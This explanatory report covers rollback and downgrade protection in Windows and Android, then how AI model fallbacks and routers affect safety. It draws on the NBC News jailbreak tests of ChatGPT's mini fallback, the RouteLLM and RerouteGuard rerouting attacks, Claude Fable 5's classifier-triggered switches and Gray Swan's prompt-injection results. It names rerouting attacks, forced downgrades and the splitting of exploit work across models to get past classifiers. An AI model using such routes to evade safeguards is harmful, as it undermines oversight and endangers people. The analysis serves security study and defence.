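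The expiry of the 2011 Secure Boot certificates doesn't make firmware reject old boot managers. *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (Space Daily, 2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the first expiry date, and *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that all four had expired by late October. Computers without the 2023 replacements still start, but they stop receiving security fixes for the boot process. Expiry can make things worse, because these computers also miss future revocations.

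### Windows Downdate

In August 2024, Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, showed that the problem went well beyond the boot manager. His tool, Windows Downdate, replaced current Windows components with older ones. Help Net Security's *"Perfect" Windows downgrade attack turns fixed vulnerabilities into zero-days* quotes him as saying this exposed a fully patched computer to thousands of past vulnerabilities.

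According to ReversingLabs, the downgraded computer still showed as fully updated and could not install new updates. An administrator who checked only the update status would therefore see nothing wrong. The status reflects Windows's record of what is installed and doesn't show how old a component the computer would accept, which is what matters to an attacker who can replace files.

The attack on system files required administrator rights, according to *CVE-2024-21302*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Windows uses *virtualization-based security* (VBS) to keep some secrets in a protected area separate from the main operating system. By restoring old VBS files, an attacker with administrator rights could get around some of these protections and steal data that those rights alone would not expose.

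Microsoft had not finished a fix when Leviev presented his work. It said that blocking so many files required rigorous testing to avoid breaking things, according to Neowin's *Microsoft posts guidance for CVE-2024-21302 VBS flaw that downgrades modern Windows PCs*. It released an optional policy the same month, fixed a related flaw in Windows Update in October 2024, and completed the protections in July 2025.

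Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes several layers of protection:

- A policy that is on by default blocks old VBS files each time Windows runs. Users can still uninstall the update that contains it.
- Administrators can add a stricter policy and lock it into the firmware. If someone then removes it or substitutes an older version, Windows won't start.
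- On some newer systems, the keys that unlock VBS data work only with the matching policy version. If an attacker rolls back both the policy and the files, the data stays encrypted.

The lock protects better against an attacker who rolls files back between restarts, but a mistake with it can leave a computer restarting repeatedly without an error message. Microsoft left it optional partly for that reason. On the newer systems, a user can roll back one update without losing access to the VBS data, but only if the administrator has not applied the lock.

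### A counter that only goes up

A version counter lets a device reject all old versions with one number, while a revocation list has to include every bad version or the certificate used to sign it. The publisher puts a number in each signed release and raises it after fixing a security flaw. The device stores the highest number it has confirmed and rejects any release with a lower one.

Suppose a phone's stored number is 7, and someone tries to start it with different releases:

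| Release | Signature | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, number 5 | Valid | 5 is less than 7 | Rejected |
| Genuine, number 7 | Valid | 7 equals 7 | Starts |
| Genuine, number 8 | Valid | 8 is more than 7 | Starts, and the stored number can rise to 8 |
| Forged, number 9 | Invalid | Irrelevant | Rejected |

The phone's maker signed release 5, so a signature check alone would accept it. The attacker can't relabel it as release 7 because the signature covers the release number, and changing that number would invalidate the signature.

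The documentation for Android's Verified Boot system calls the number in the release the *rollback index*. A device can store several indexes for different parts of the system. If *r*ₙ is the index in part *n* of the release and *s*ₙ is the stored index for that part, the device accepts the release only if *r*ₙ ≥ *s*ₙ for every *n*. A device with stored indexes of 7 and 3 rejects a release with indexes of 8 and 2, even though the release's first part is newer than required.

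The device also has to raise the stored number at the right time. Many Android phones keep two copies of the system so that they can return to the old one if an update fails. Suppose copy A has index 7 and the phone installs an update with index 8 as copy B. If the phone raised its stored number to 8 immediately and copy B then failed to start, it would reject copy A, the only working copy. Android therefore recommends keeping the number at 7 until copy B has started successfully. An attacker can still use copy A until the next restart, when the phone raises the number to 8 and stops accepting that copy.

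The stored number needs protection too, or an attacker could reset it to zero. Android requires *tamper-evident storage*, which lets the device detect whether the main operating system has changed the number. The publisher must also raise the number in its releases. The number defaults to 0 in Android's build system, so if a manufacturer never sets it, every genuine release passes the check, however old.

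The Windows boot manager itself compares its version number with the counter in the firmware and refuses to run if its own number is lower. Boot managers from before July 2024 don't contain this check, so the counter can't stop them. Microsoft therefore needs to revoke the 2011 certificate to block those files, but can use the counter to block later ones.

### Updates that an attacker withholds

A device can't use a counter to detect that it is missing an update. If a phone has release 7 and an attacker blocks release 8, the phone continues to accept release 7 because nothing has raised its stored number. The Update Framework, an open-source design for secure software updates, calls this an *indefinite freeze attack*. The attacker keeps sending the device the same out-of-date files to prevent it from detecting newer ones.

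The framework gives the signed list of current releases an expiry date. When a device gets the list, it checks that the signature is valid, that the version number is not lower than the last list's, and that the list hasn't expired. If the publisher renews the list every day and each list is valid for a week, an attacker can hide a new release for at most a week before the device detects a problem. The device also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired list look current.

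The publisher has to keep signing new lists even when it has no new software to release. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these regular signatures as "by far the most controversial part" of the framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. If the publisher's signing system is down for longer than a list stays valid, honest users can't get updates. Expiring trust can also cause problems for devices that have been out of use. Microsoft is replacing certificates for its Windows Update service before they expire in May and June 2027, and its *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns organisations to review outdated devices before then.

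Attackers can also abuse counters by raising them too far. In a *fast-forward attack*, the attacker gives the listed files very high version numbers, so the device treats every later genuine update as a rollback. If the attacker uses the highest possible number, the publisher can never exceed it.

### What rollback protection costs

The most direct drawback is that users can't go back after a faulty update. If release 8 makes a phone's camera fail and the stored number has already risen, the owner can't return to release 7. The publisher can reissue the old code as release 9, but that brings back the flaw that release 8 fixed. Raising the stored number only for security fixes reduces this problem, because users can move freely between releases with the same number.

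Blocking old signed software also stops some older equipment and programs from working, even where nobody has attacked them. Windows updates since 14 April 2026 have blocked some drivers with known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) says that some backup programs that use one of these drivers may now fail to open disk images. People may need those programs to recover their files.

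Owners also lose some control over their devices. An owner may want an old release because it runs faster or supports a discontinued accessory, but a locked phone can't distinguish that owner from an attacker. Android lets a device be *unlocked*, which turns off the rollback check. Android's *Device Integrity* rules require the user to confirm this physically, and the phone must erase its user data so that a thief can't unlock it to read the owner's files. On Google's Pixel phones since the Pixel 2, owners can also install their own signing key and lock the phone again, so they can decide whose software to trust and still have rollback protection.

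### Copies on other hardware

All these defences depend on the device carrying out the check. A phone with a stored number of 7 rejects a signed file with the number 5, but an unlocked phone may run it, and so may another machine that never checks the number. The same limit applies to downloaded model weights, because releasing a later version has no effect on a copy running on someone's own computer.

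Rollback protection works best when the device's owner wants it and the attacker is someone else. A person who wants the old version and controls the hardware can choose hardware without the check. Microsoft said in its 2023 guidance that the boot manager flaw adds no risk on computers with Secure Boot off, since they have no Secure Boot protection to bypass.

A provider can still withhold a service that the old software needs. With *remote attestation*, a device sends evidence of the software it started with, and a server decides whether to trust the device. Microsoft's attestation services, for example, require a minimum version of the virtualization-based security (VBS) policy before they report a computer as healthy. A company can keep unhealthy computers off its network, but it can't stop them from running old software offline.

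## ChatGPT's automatic switch to smaller models

OpenAI decides which models people can use in ChatGPT, so it can close a weaker route completely. A phone maker can't do that once an owner has unlocked the phone. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT automatically switched users to a smaller model after they reached a message limit. Two months later, journalists reported that a jailbreak that failed on the main model worked about half the time on the smaller one.

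### How GPT-5 chose a model

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5, describes several models under one name. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, worked through harder ones before replying. A *router* chose between them for each request based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and what the user had asked for. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand and which answers they preferred.

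Each of the two models had a smaller "mini" version, which took over when a user reached a usage limit. At the time of the journalists' tests, the limit was 10 messages every five hours for free accounts and 160 messages every three hours for paid Plus accounts. A free user could reach the fallback in a few minutes of ordinary use, without manipulating the router.

The router's choice of model affected safety even before anyone reached a limit. OpenAI tested both full-size models with known jailbreaks on several kinds of harmful request. Depending on the subject, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.1% to 0.5% of the time, and the fast model 2.2% to 6.6% of the time. On requests about non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers about 13 times as often as the reasoning model.

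### The NBC News tests

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes how reporters tried a single jailbreak on several OpenAI models and got hundreds of harmful answers to requests for help with things like homemade explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NBC News did not publish the jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several of the models.

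| Model | How people could get it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT's fallback after the usage limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | An older model still offered in ChatGPT | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) |

When the reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, all four refused to answer questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

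NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI, which had asked the public in August to report vulnerabilities. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm breaks OpenAI's usage policies and can get a user banned. The spokesperson added that the company constantly refines its models and regularly holds events to find weaknesses. OpenAI also said that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before its release that April. NBC News reported no explanation from OpenAI of why the fallback model answered requests that the main model refused.

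Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 of the answers about biological weapons. Many of the individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed that carrying out such a plan is still very hard, but said that having an endlessly patient expert is more useful than having none. All 10 answers came from gpt-oss-120b, so the review provides no direct evidence about the quality of GPT-5-mini's answers.

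### How far the figures go

Twenty tests are too few to show that GPT-5 was immune. If the jailbreak worked 14% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 20 refusals in a row. But the small sample can't explain the gap between GPT-5 and its fallback. A model that complied 49% of the time would have about a 1 in 700,000 chance of refusing 20 independent requests in a row.

A bigger limitation is that the tests used only one jailbreak. Jailbreaks often work on one model and fail on another, so a different one might have worked on GPT-5 and failed on GPT-5-mini. The tests show that some harmful requests were much easier to get through on the fallback, but they don't measure how safe either model was in general.

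It is also unclear which mini model NBC News tested, because it does not say whether it used ChatGPT or the API. ChatGPT had one mini for the fast model and another for the reasoning model, but OpenAI offered developers only the reasoning mini through its API. If NBC News used the API, the 49% applies to gpt-5-thinking-mini, and the mini that replaced the fast model after the limit could have done better or worse.

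### How OpenAI tested the minis

For biology, OpenAI extended its main safeguards to one of the fallback models. It treated gpt-5-thinking as potentially able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and monitored all traffic to that model and gpt-5-thinking-mini. A fast classifier identified conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked whether each answer was safe to show. On difficult test sets, the classifier caught 96% of the biology conversations and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content. OpenAI does not list the fast model or its mini version among the models this system monitored.

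OpenAI also measured how often each reasoning model gave a safe answer without help from the monitors:

| Test set | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from biology experts | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 95.7% | 96.8% |

The mini did slightly better on both, which seems inconsistent with a 49% failure rate. This may be partly because OpenAI averaged over many different prompts, whereas the reporters repeatedly used one jailbreak they knew worked. OpenAI's figures cover biology, while the reporters also asked about explosives and nuclear weapons, which a biology monitor isn't designed to catch. NBC News does not break down the 49% by subject, so we can't tell whether the biology safeguards failed.

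People looking for new jailbreaks concentrated on the flagship model, gpt-5-thinking. Nineteen testers with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours on it through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. In a separate public contest, participants made 28,367 attempts against the same model, and just under 1% succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the system card.

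An appendix gives the minis' results on OpenAI's standard tests, including one with known jailbreaks. A fixed set of prompts is easy to run on every model, but it is less likely than a determined person to find an unknown weakness. So at launch, OpenAI had tested the minis less thoroughly than the model they replaced.

OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking-mini the same biological monitoring as gpt-5-thinking, which suggests that it did not consider the mini too weak to be dangerous. The argument for testing a smaller model less is that it knows less, so its help with a weapon would probably be less reliable. Without web access, the mini correctly answered 22% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, compared with 55% for the full model, but web search makes up for some of the missing knowledge.

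### Research on routers

Researchers have studied the same problem in routers that outsiders can examine. Most of these routers choose between two models by estimating, for each request *q*, the probability *P*(*q*) that the stronger model will give the better answer. They use the stronger model if *P*(*q*) is at least some threshold *α*, and the cheaper one otherwise, regardless of which model is safer. Raising *α* saves money by sending more requests to the cheaper model.

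In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested three routers from the open-source collection RouteLLM and two commercial routers from Amazon. They gave each router a set of harmful requests and recorded which models it sent them to.

| Router | Weaker and stronger models | Harmful requests sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 96% |
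| RouteLLM, BERT | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 92% |
| RouteLLM, causal language model | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 52% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% |
| Amazon, Meta models | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 31% |

Nobody had manipulated the routers to get these results. Mistral 7B answered every harmful request it received, while GPT-4o refused all of the plainly worded ones. A product using the matrix factorisation router would therefore have answered about 96% of plain harmful requests, compared with none using GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o still answered 60% of the requests that used a more persuasive style of jailbreak. Kassem and colleagues did not report how often the models behind Amazon's routers refused, so the 90% figure for the Anthropic router doesn't mean that 90% of harmful requests succeeded.

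The routers seemed to respond more to a request's subject than to its difficulty. They sent even very simple programming and arithmetic questions to the stronger model. RouteLLM's routers learned from synthetic examples and from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled training examples. The routers may also have learned from the votes that strong models do badly on such requests, because people often prefer an answer to a refusal. The experiments did not test that explanation.

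#### Deliberate rerouting

An attacker may also try to influence the router's choice. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that add text to a request to change the router's estimate. The tests used four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the stronger model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weaker one. The 250 harmful prompts consisted of 50 questions, each asked once directly and once with each of four known jailbreaks. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral to 76%.

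They set *α* so that each router sent half of the prompts to each model before the attack. The table shows the most effective rerouting attack on each router.

| Router | Harmful answers before attack | Harmful answers after attack | Prompts sent to Mixtral after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 96.2% |
| Similarity ranking | 45.2% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 61.4% |
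| Causal language model | 40.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% |

For the matrix factorisation router, a weighted average of the two models' rates almost exactly reproduces these results. If a share *w* of the prompts goes to Mixtral, the expected rate of harmful answers is *w* × 76% + (1 − *w*) × 10.4%. That gives 43.2% when *w* is 50% and 73.5% when *w* is 96.2%. The attack raised the rate by sending more prompts to Mixtral, without making either model less safe.

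The other routers resisted manipulation better, and some attacks on the causal language model router backfired by sending more prompts to GPT-4o. Even with a router that nobody could manipulate, the rate of harmful answers in this setup would be about 43%, four times the rate for GPT-4o alone. Most of the extra risk would remain unless the developer made the weaker model safer or stopped the router from sending it harmful requests.

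RerouteGuard, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, is a filter that runs before the router:

1. It pairs the new request with four ordinary requests from its training data.
2. A small language model judges whether the two requests in each pair are of the same kind.
3. If most of the pairs don't match, the filter blocks the new request.

In tests, the filter caught nearly all of the rerouting attempts. It wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average, and about 4% of difficult but harmless questions. Each check took about 0.009 seconds, far less than the routers took. By contrast, having four routers vote on each request barely helped, because text that caused one to misroute a request usually had the same effect on the others.

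The filter did less well against attackers who knew its inner workings and designed their text to avoid it, and 26% to 32% of their attempts succeeded. The evidence for using it as a safety measure is also incomplete, because the tests of how well it stops attacks used simple, harmless requests that an attacker wanted to send to the stronger model to run up costs. An attacker seeking dangerous help wants to reach the weaker model instead, and the filter may not recognise those attempts as reliably.

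None of these experiments included GPT-5's router. *PROMISQROUTE*, by the AI security vendor Adversa AI, claims that attackers can word a request so that ChatGPT sends it to a less secure model. OpenAI gave all of the GPT-5 models similar safety training, so they probably differ less in safety than GPT-4o and Mistral 7B do. But OpenAI's jailbreak tests found a clear gap between the fast and reasoning models, so GPT-5 likely has the same kind of risk to a smaller degree.

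### Switching to a stronger model for safety

A router can also improve safety by sending risky conversations to the model that handles them best. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* reports that ChatGPT used to send both sensitive and complex requests to its more capable reasoning model. GPT-5's jailbreak results support this approach, since the reasoning model was harder to trick than the non-reasoning model.

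On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its Free and low-cost Go plans to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* linked it to users' expectation that faster is better. If protection for sensitive conversations depended on the same switch, most of ChatGPT's users may have lost that protection.

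When OpenAI ended automatic switching for the paid Plus and Pro plans in September 2026, it stated more explicitly in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The entry doesn't explain what prompts a safety switch, which model takes over, or whether the switch still works after a user reaches a limit.

Age is another reason for switching. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a more protected version of ChatGPT for anyone the company identifies as under 18, and plans for a system that would predict users' ages. Both kinds of switch depend on detection, so a person stays on the ordinary version if the system doesn't recognise a conversation as sensitive or a user as under 18. If it flags too many conversations or users, adults get a restricted service and harmless questions take longer to answer.

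### Usage limits since GPT-5

OpenAI kept the mini fallback for later models but has since stopped using it for free text chats:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Mini versions take over when users reach GPT-5's limits |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini becomes the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking on paid plans |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant Mini becomes the fallback for GPT-5.5 Instant |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default for Free and Go users, with unlimited text chats |
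| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna becomes the default for Free and Go users, and GPT-6 Sol for paid plans |

OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe the March change, and its notes on ChatGPT describe the later ones. Users couldn't select GPT-5.5 Instant Mini from the menu and got it only after reaching a limit, which would have made the model harder for outsiders to test.

Free ChatGPT users no longer fall back to a smaller model in text chats because they now start with one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* names the free model as GPT-5.6 Luna, not GPT-6 Luna. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* says Luna was the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The FAQ describes everyday text messages as unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse. Other features, such as image creation, have separate limits, and users who reach one have to wait.

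This removes the path that NBC News tested, in which free users who used up their allowance got a model that was easier to trick. It also makes the small model's safeguards much more important, since that model now answers free users from their first message. Because free users no longer have a fixed message limit, someone trying to jailbreak the model can make more attempts unless OpenAI's abuse systems block them.

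The announcement of GPT-6 in ChatGPT doesn't explain what happens when paying users reach a limit. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro users to a mini model in voice conversations, so it doesn't always handle limits by switching to a smaller model.

OpenAI's recent announcements don't show whether it now tests its small models as thoroughly as its large ones. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, it reported a better tone, more personal answers and fewer factual problems than the previous fallback, but gave no safety results. A short product note wouldn't necessarily include them, so their absence is weak evidence of a gap in testing. The GPT-5 system card is stronger evidence, but it covers models from 2025 and can't show how carefully OpenAI tested Luna.

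## Claude's switch to a less capable model for risky requests

Since launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic has used a less capable Opus model as a safeguard to answer requests that look dangerous. A weaker model should be less useful to someone planning harm, and a person whose harmless question sets off the safeguard still gets an answer. ChatGPT made the same kind of switch when users ran out of messages, and the smaller model they got was easier to trick.

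Anthropic released the underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has the extra safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also share one set of parameters, followed on 1 September.

### What sets off a switch

Safety classifiers check every request and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. A user can therefore trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious.

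Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A *probe* screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. The probe passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation.

The destination depends on the subject and on the model the user chose:

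| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 (Opus 4.8 at launch) | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Building frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | No recommended fallback | Blocked | Blocked |

Offensive cybersecurity includes writing malware and *exploits*, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source. *Dual-use* biology is research, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve medicine or weapons.

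Claude's apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes back. Changing back often triggers another switch because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

Anthropic treats attempts to extract the model's reasoning differently because of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic warned that distilling it could spread nearly the same capabilities without the safeguards, and it sent suspected attempts to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and 5.5 block them instead, probably because an Opus model's reasoning is also valuable to competitors, so switching would give them a slightly worse version of what Anthropic wants to protect. Ordinary users lose little, since they can still ask Claude to explain an answer.

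### Switching in the API

In the API, a flagged request returns a refusal that names the subject area, and no other model answers unless the developer has arranged it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three from a permitted list. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that developers can't turn on fallback for a whole account and must request it in each call. If a developer forgets to do so in the code behind a "retry" button, flagged requests sent with that button are refused.

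This design fails closed. Only a classifier's decision can start the fallback, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands. If Fable itself is overloaded, the request returns an error. An attacker therefore can't trigger a switch just by making requests fail, which is how the POODLE attack made web browsers fall back to an older protocol.

After a request falls back, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they also allow fallbacks. This saves the customer from paying for attempts that would probably fail again.

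At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for them in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It chose these categories because they produce few false positives. Cybersecurity blocks are still free, so mistaken blocks are probably more common in that category.

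In 2025, the fallback was less formal. Anthropic suggested in its developer documentation that customers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4, which had different usage restrictions. Customers had to switch models in their own code. The API can now switch automatically where Anthropic recommends a fallback model for the flagged subject, but Anthropic recommends none for reasoning extraction.

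### When a weaker model is a safe destination

The switch is sound only if the fallback model is too weak to give serious help in that subject, or has adequate safeguards of its own. Suppose the classifiers catch a share *d* of dangerous requests. Let *f* be the chance that Fable gives serious help with a dangerous request that reaches it, and *p* the same chance for the Opus model. The overall chance of serious help is then:

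(1 − *d*) × *f* + *d* × *p*

With invented figures of 99% for *d*, 50% for *f* and 1% for *p*, the result is about 1.5%. If *p* is 20%, the result rises to 20.3%, and a perfect classifier would barely lower it. Refusing every flagged request would remove the second term, but users whose harmless requests were flagged would get no answer.

Someone intent on misuse could choose Opus directly. The switch gives that person little they couldn't already get from Anthropic, so a high value of *p* is a reason to improve the safeguards on Opus itself. Anthropic reasons similarly about cybersecurity. Its classifiers fired consistently in all its tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over the older model.

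Opus 4.8 is not necessarily harmless. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic is more cautious, calling Opus 4.8 highly capable and giving it separate safety systems.

Anthropic's choice of fallback models shows how the condition works in practice. In one test, models tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Opus 5 would therefore be a poor fallback for hacking requests, and those it receives go to Opus 4.8.

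Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 and lets it handle biology questions flagged on Fable 5. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable 5's and a fallback to Opus 5.

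At launch, Anthropic said that flagged requests in the apps would go to the most recent Opus model. Under that rule, after the release of Opus 5.5, flagged biology requests would have gone to a model that needed the same protection as the original one. The current arrangement avoids this, although it relies mostly on Anthropic's own measurements of what each model can do.

### When the user is the victim

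The argument for a weaker model assumes that the user is the one trying to cause harm. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for the user, such as an instruction to forward the user's private messages. The user then needs a model that resists manipulation, but the weaker model may be easier to manipulate.

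Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 with the switch on. The tests used a benchmark of 1,804 known attacks and two versions of Shade, an automated attacker that improves through training.

| Test | Requests that fell back | Attack success on fallback model | Attack success on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Shade, coding tasks | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
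| Stronger Shade, coding tasks | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |

Anthropic reports an overall success rate of 56.87% for the stronger attacker. Every success came from a request that Opus 4.8 answered, so the success rate on those requests works out to about 89%.

The switch made no difference on the known attacks, but in the coding tests it accounted for every successful attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the combined system. The figures largely support this for prompt injection in coding.

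These results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8. The classifiers decided which requests each model received, so the two groups of requests probably differed. Gray Swan also trained the first version of Shade against earlier Claude models, which may have made its attacks more effective against an older model such as Opus 4.8. Anthropic adds that both versions of Shade had unrealistic advantages, including 200 attempts at each scenario and training on the test scenarios.

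Extra probes that look for injected instructions cut the overall success rates to 2.05% for the first attacker and 12.80% for the stronger one. A better choice of fallback model might also help. The first attacker succeeded in only 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, and Sonnet 5 answered every request itself. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't simply rise with capability, so a fallback model could be weak at hacking and still hard to manipulate.

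The classifiers read files and web pages as well as the user's words, so an outsider who controls some of that text might be able to cause a switch to the less capable model. This would be a forced downgrade, like those used against web encryption. The results don't separate switches caused by the attacks from switches that happened because the coding task already looked like hacking.

Anthropic also ran a broader audit, with about 720 simulated investigations of each model, and found that fallbacks made Fable 5.1's behaviour slightly worse on several measures. It points out that the fallback model is less able to help with serious harm. That is reassuring about misuse, but it doesn't help a user whose agent leaks private files, because leaking files takes little skill.

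### How hard the classifiers are to avoid

A dangerous request reaches the weaker model only if the classifiers flag it. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, and none found a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

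The testing company Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests for help with tasks based on publicly documented flaws. It got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers to harmless-looking requests with work by a less capable model. The less capable model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own.

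If Anthropic is right, these four exploits added little risk. They still show a limit of judging requests one conversation at a time, since Fable 5.1 never received the whole task. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

### False positives

Anthropic tuned the first classifiers to be cautious and said in its launch announcement that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A figure of 0.05% has also circulated, but the announcement supports the higher one. The share of individual requests affected could be much lower, because a long session counts as having a fallback even if only one of its requests triggered a classifier.

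The rate also varies greatly with the kind of work. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult technical tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8. An average over all sessions is therefore a poor guide to how often a programmer or a biologist encounters a fallback.

False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 out of a million biology questions are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 99 dangerous questions and 49,995 harmless ones, or about 505 false alarms for each dangerous question caught. A false alarm does less harm when it leads to a fallback instead of a refusal, though scientists who need the best model are still left with a weaker one.

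In the weeks after launch, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's very broad biology classifier by rewriting the rules it learns from, consulting experts and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the update announced on 7 August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. Anthropic checked that the new classifier generally caught harmful and dual-use content, but the 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through.

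Users can also mistake the switch for a decline in the model itself. According to paddo, many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July after a US export ban. An outside benchmark then showed that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1, but the classifiers still affect unrelated work. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The tasks included physics simulation and formal proofs but, by paddo's reading, no cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain some of the gap. Anthropic attributes the gap to its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervening on some tasks.

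### A safeguard that users could not see

At first, Fable 5 handled requests about developing frontier language models in a different way. It neither switched models nor told the user. As jc-aiwiki, an online AI reference site, summarises the original system card, Anthropic reduced the quality of the model's help by three methods:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
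- *Steering vectors* push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it.

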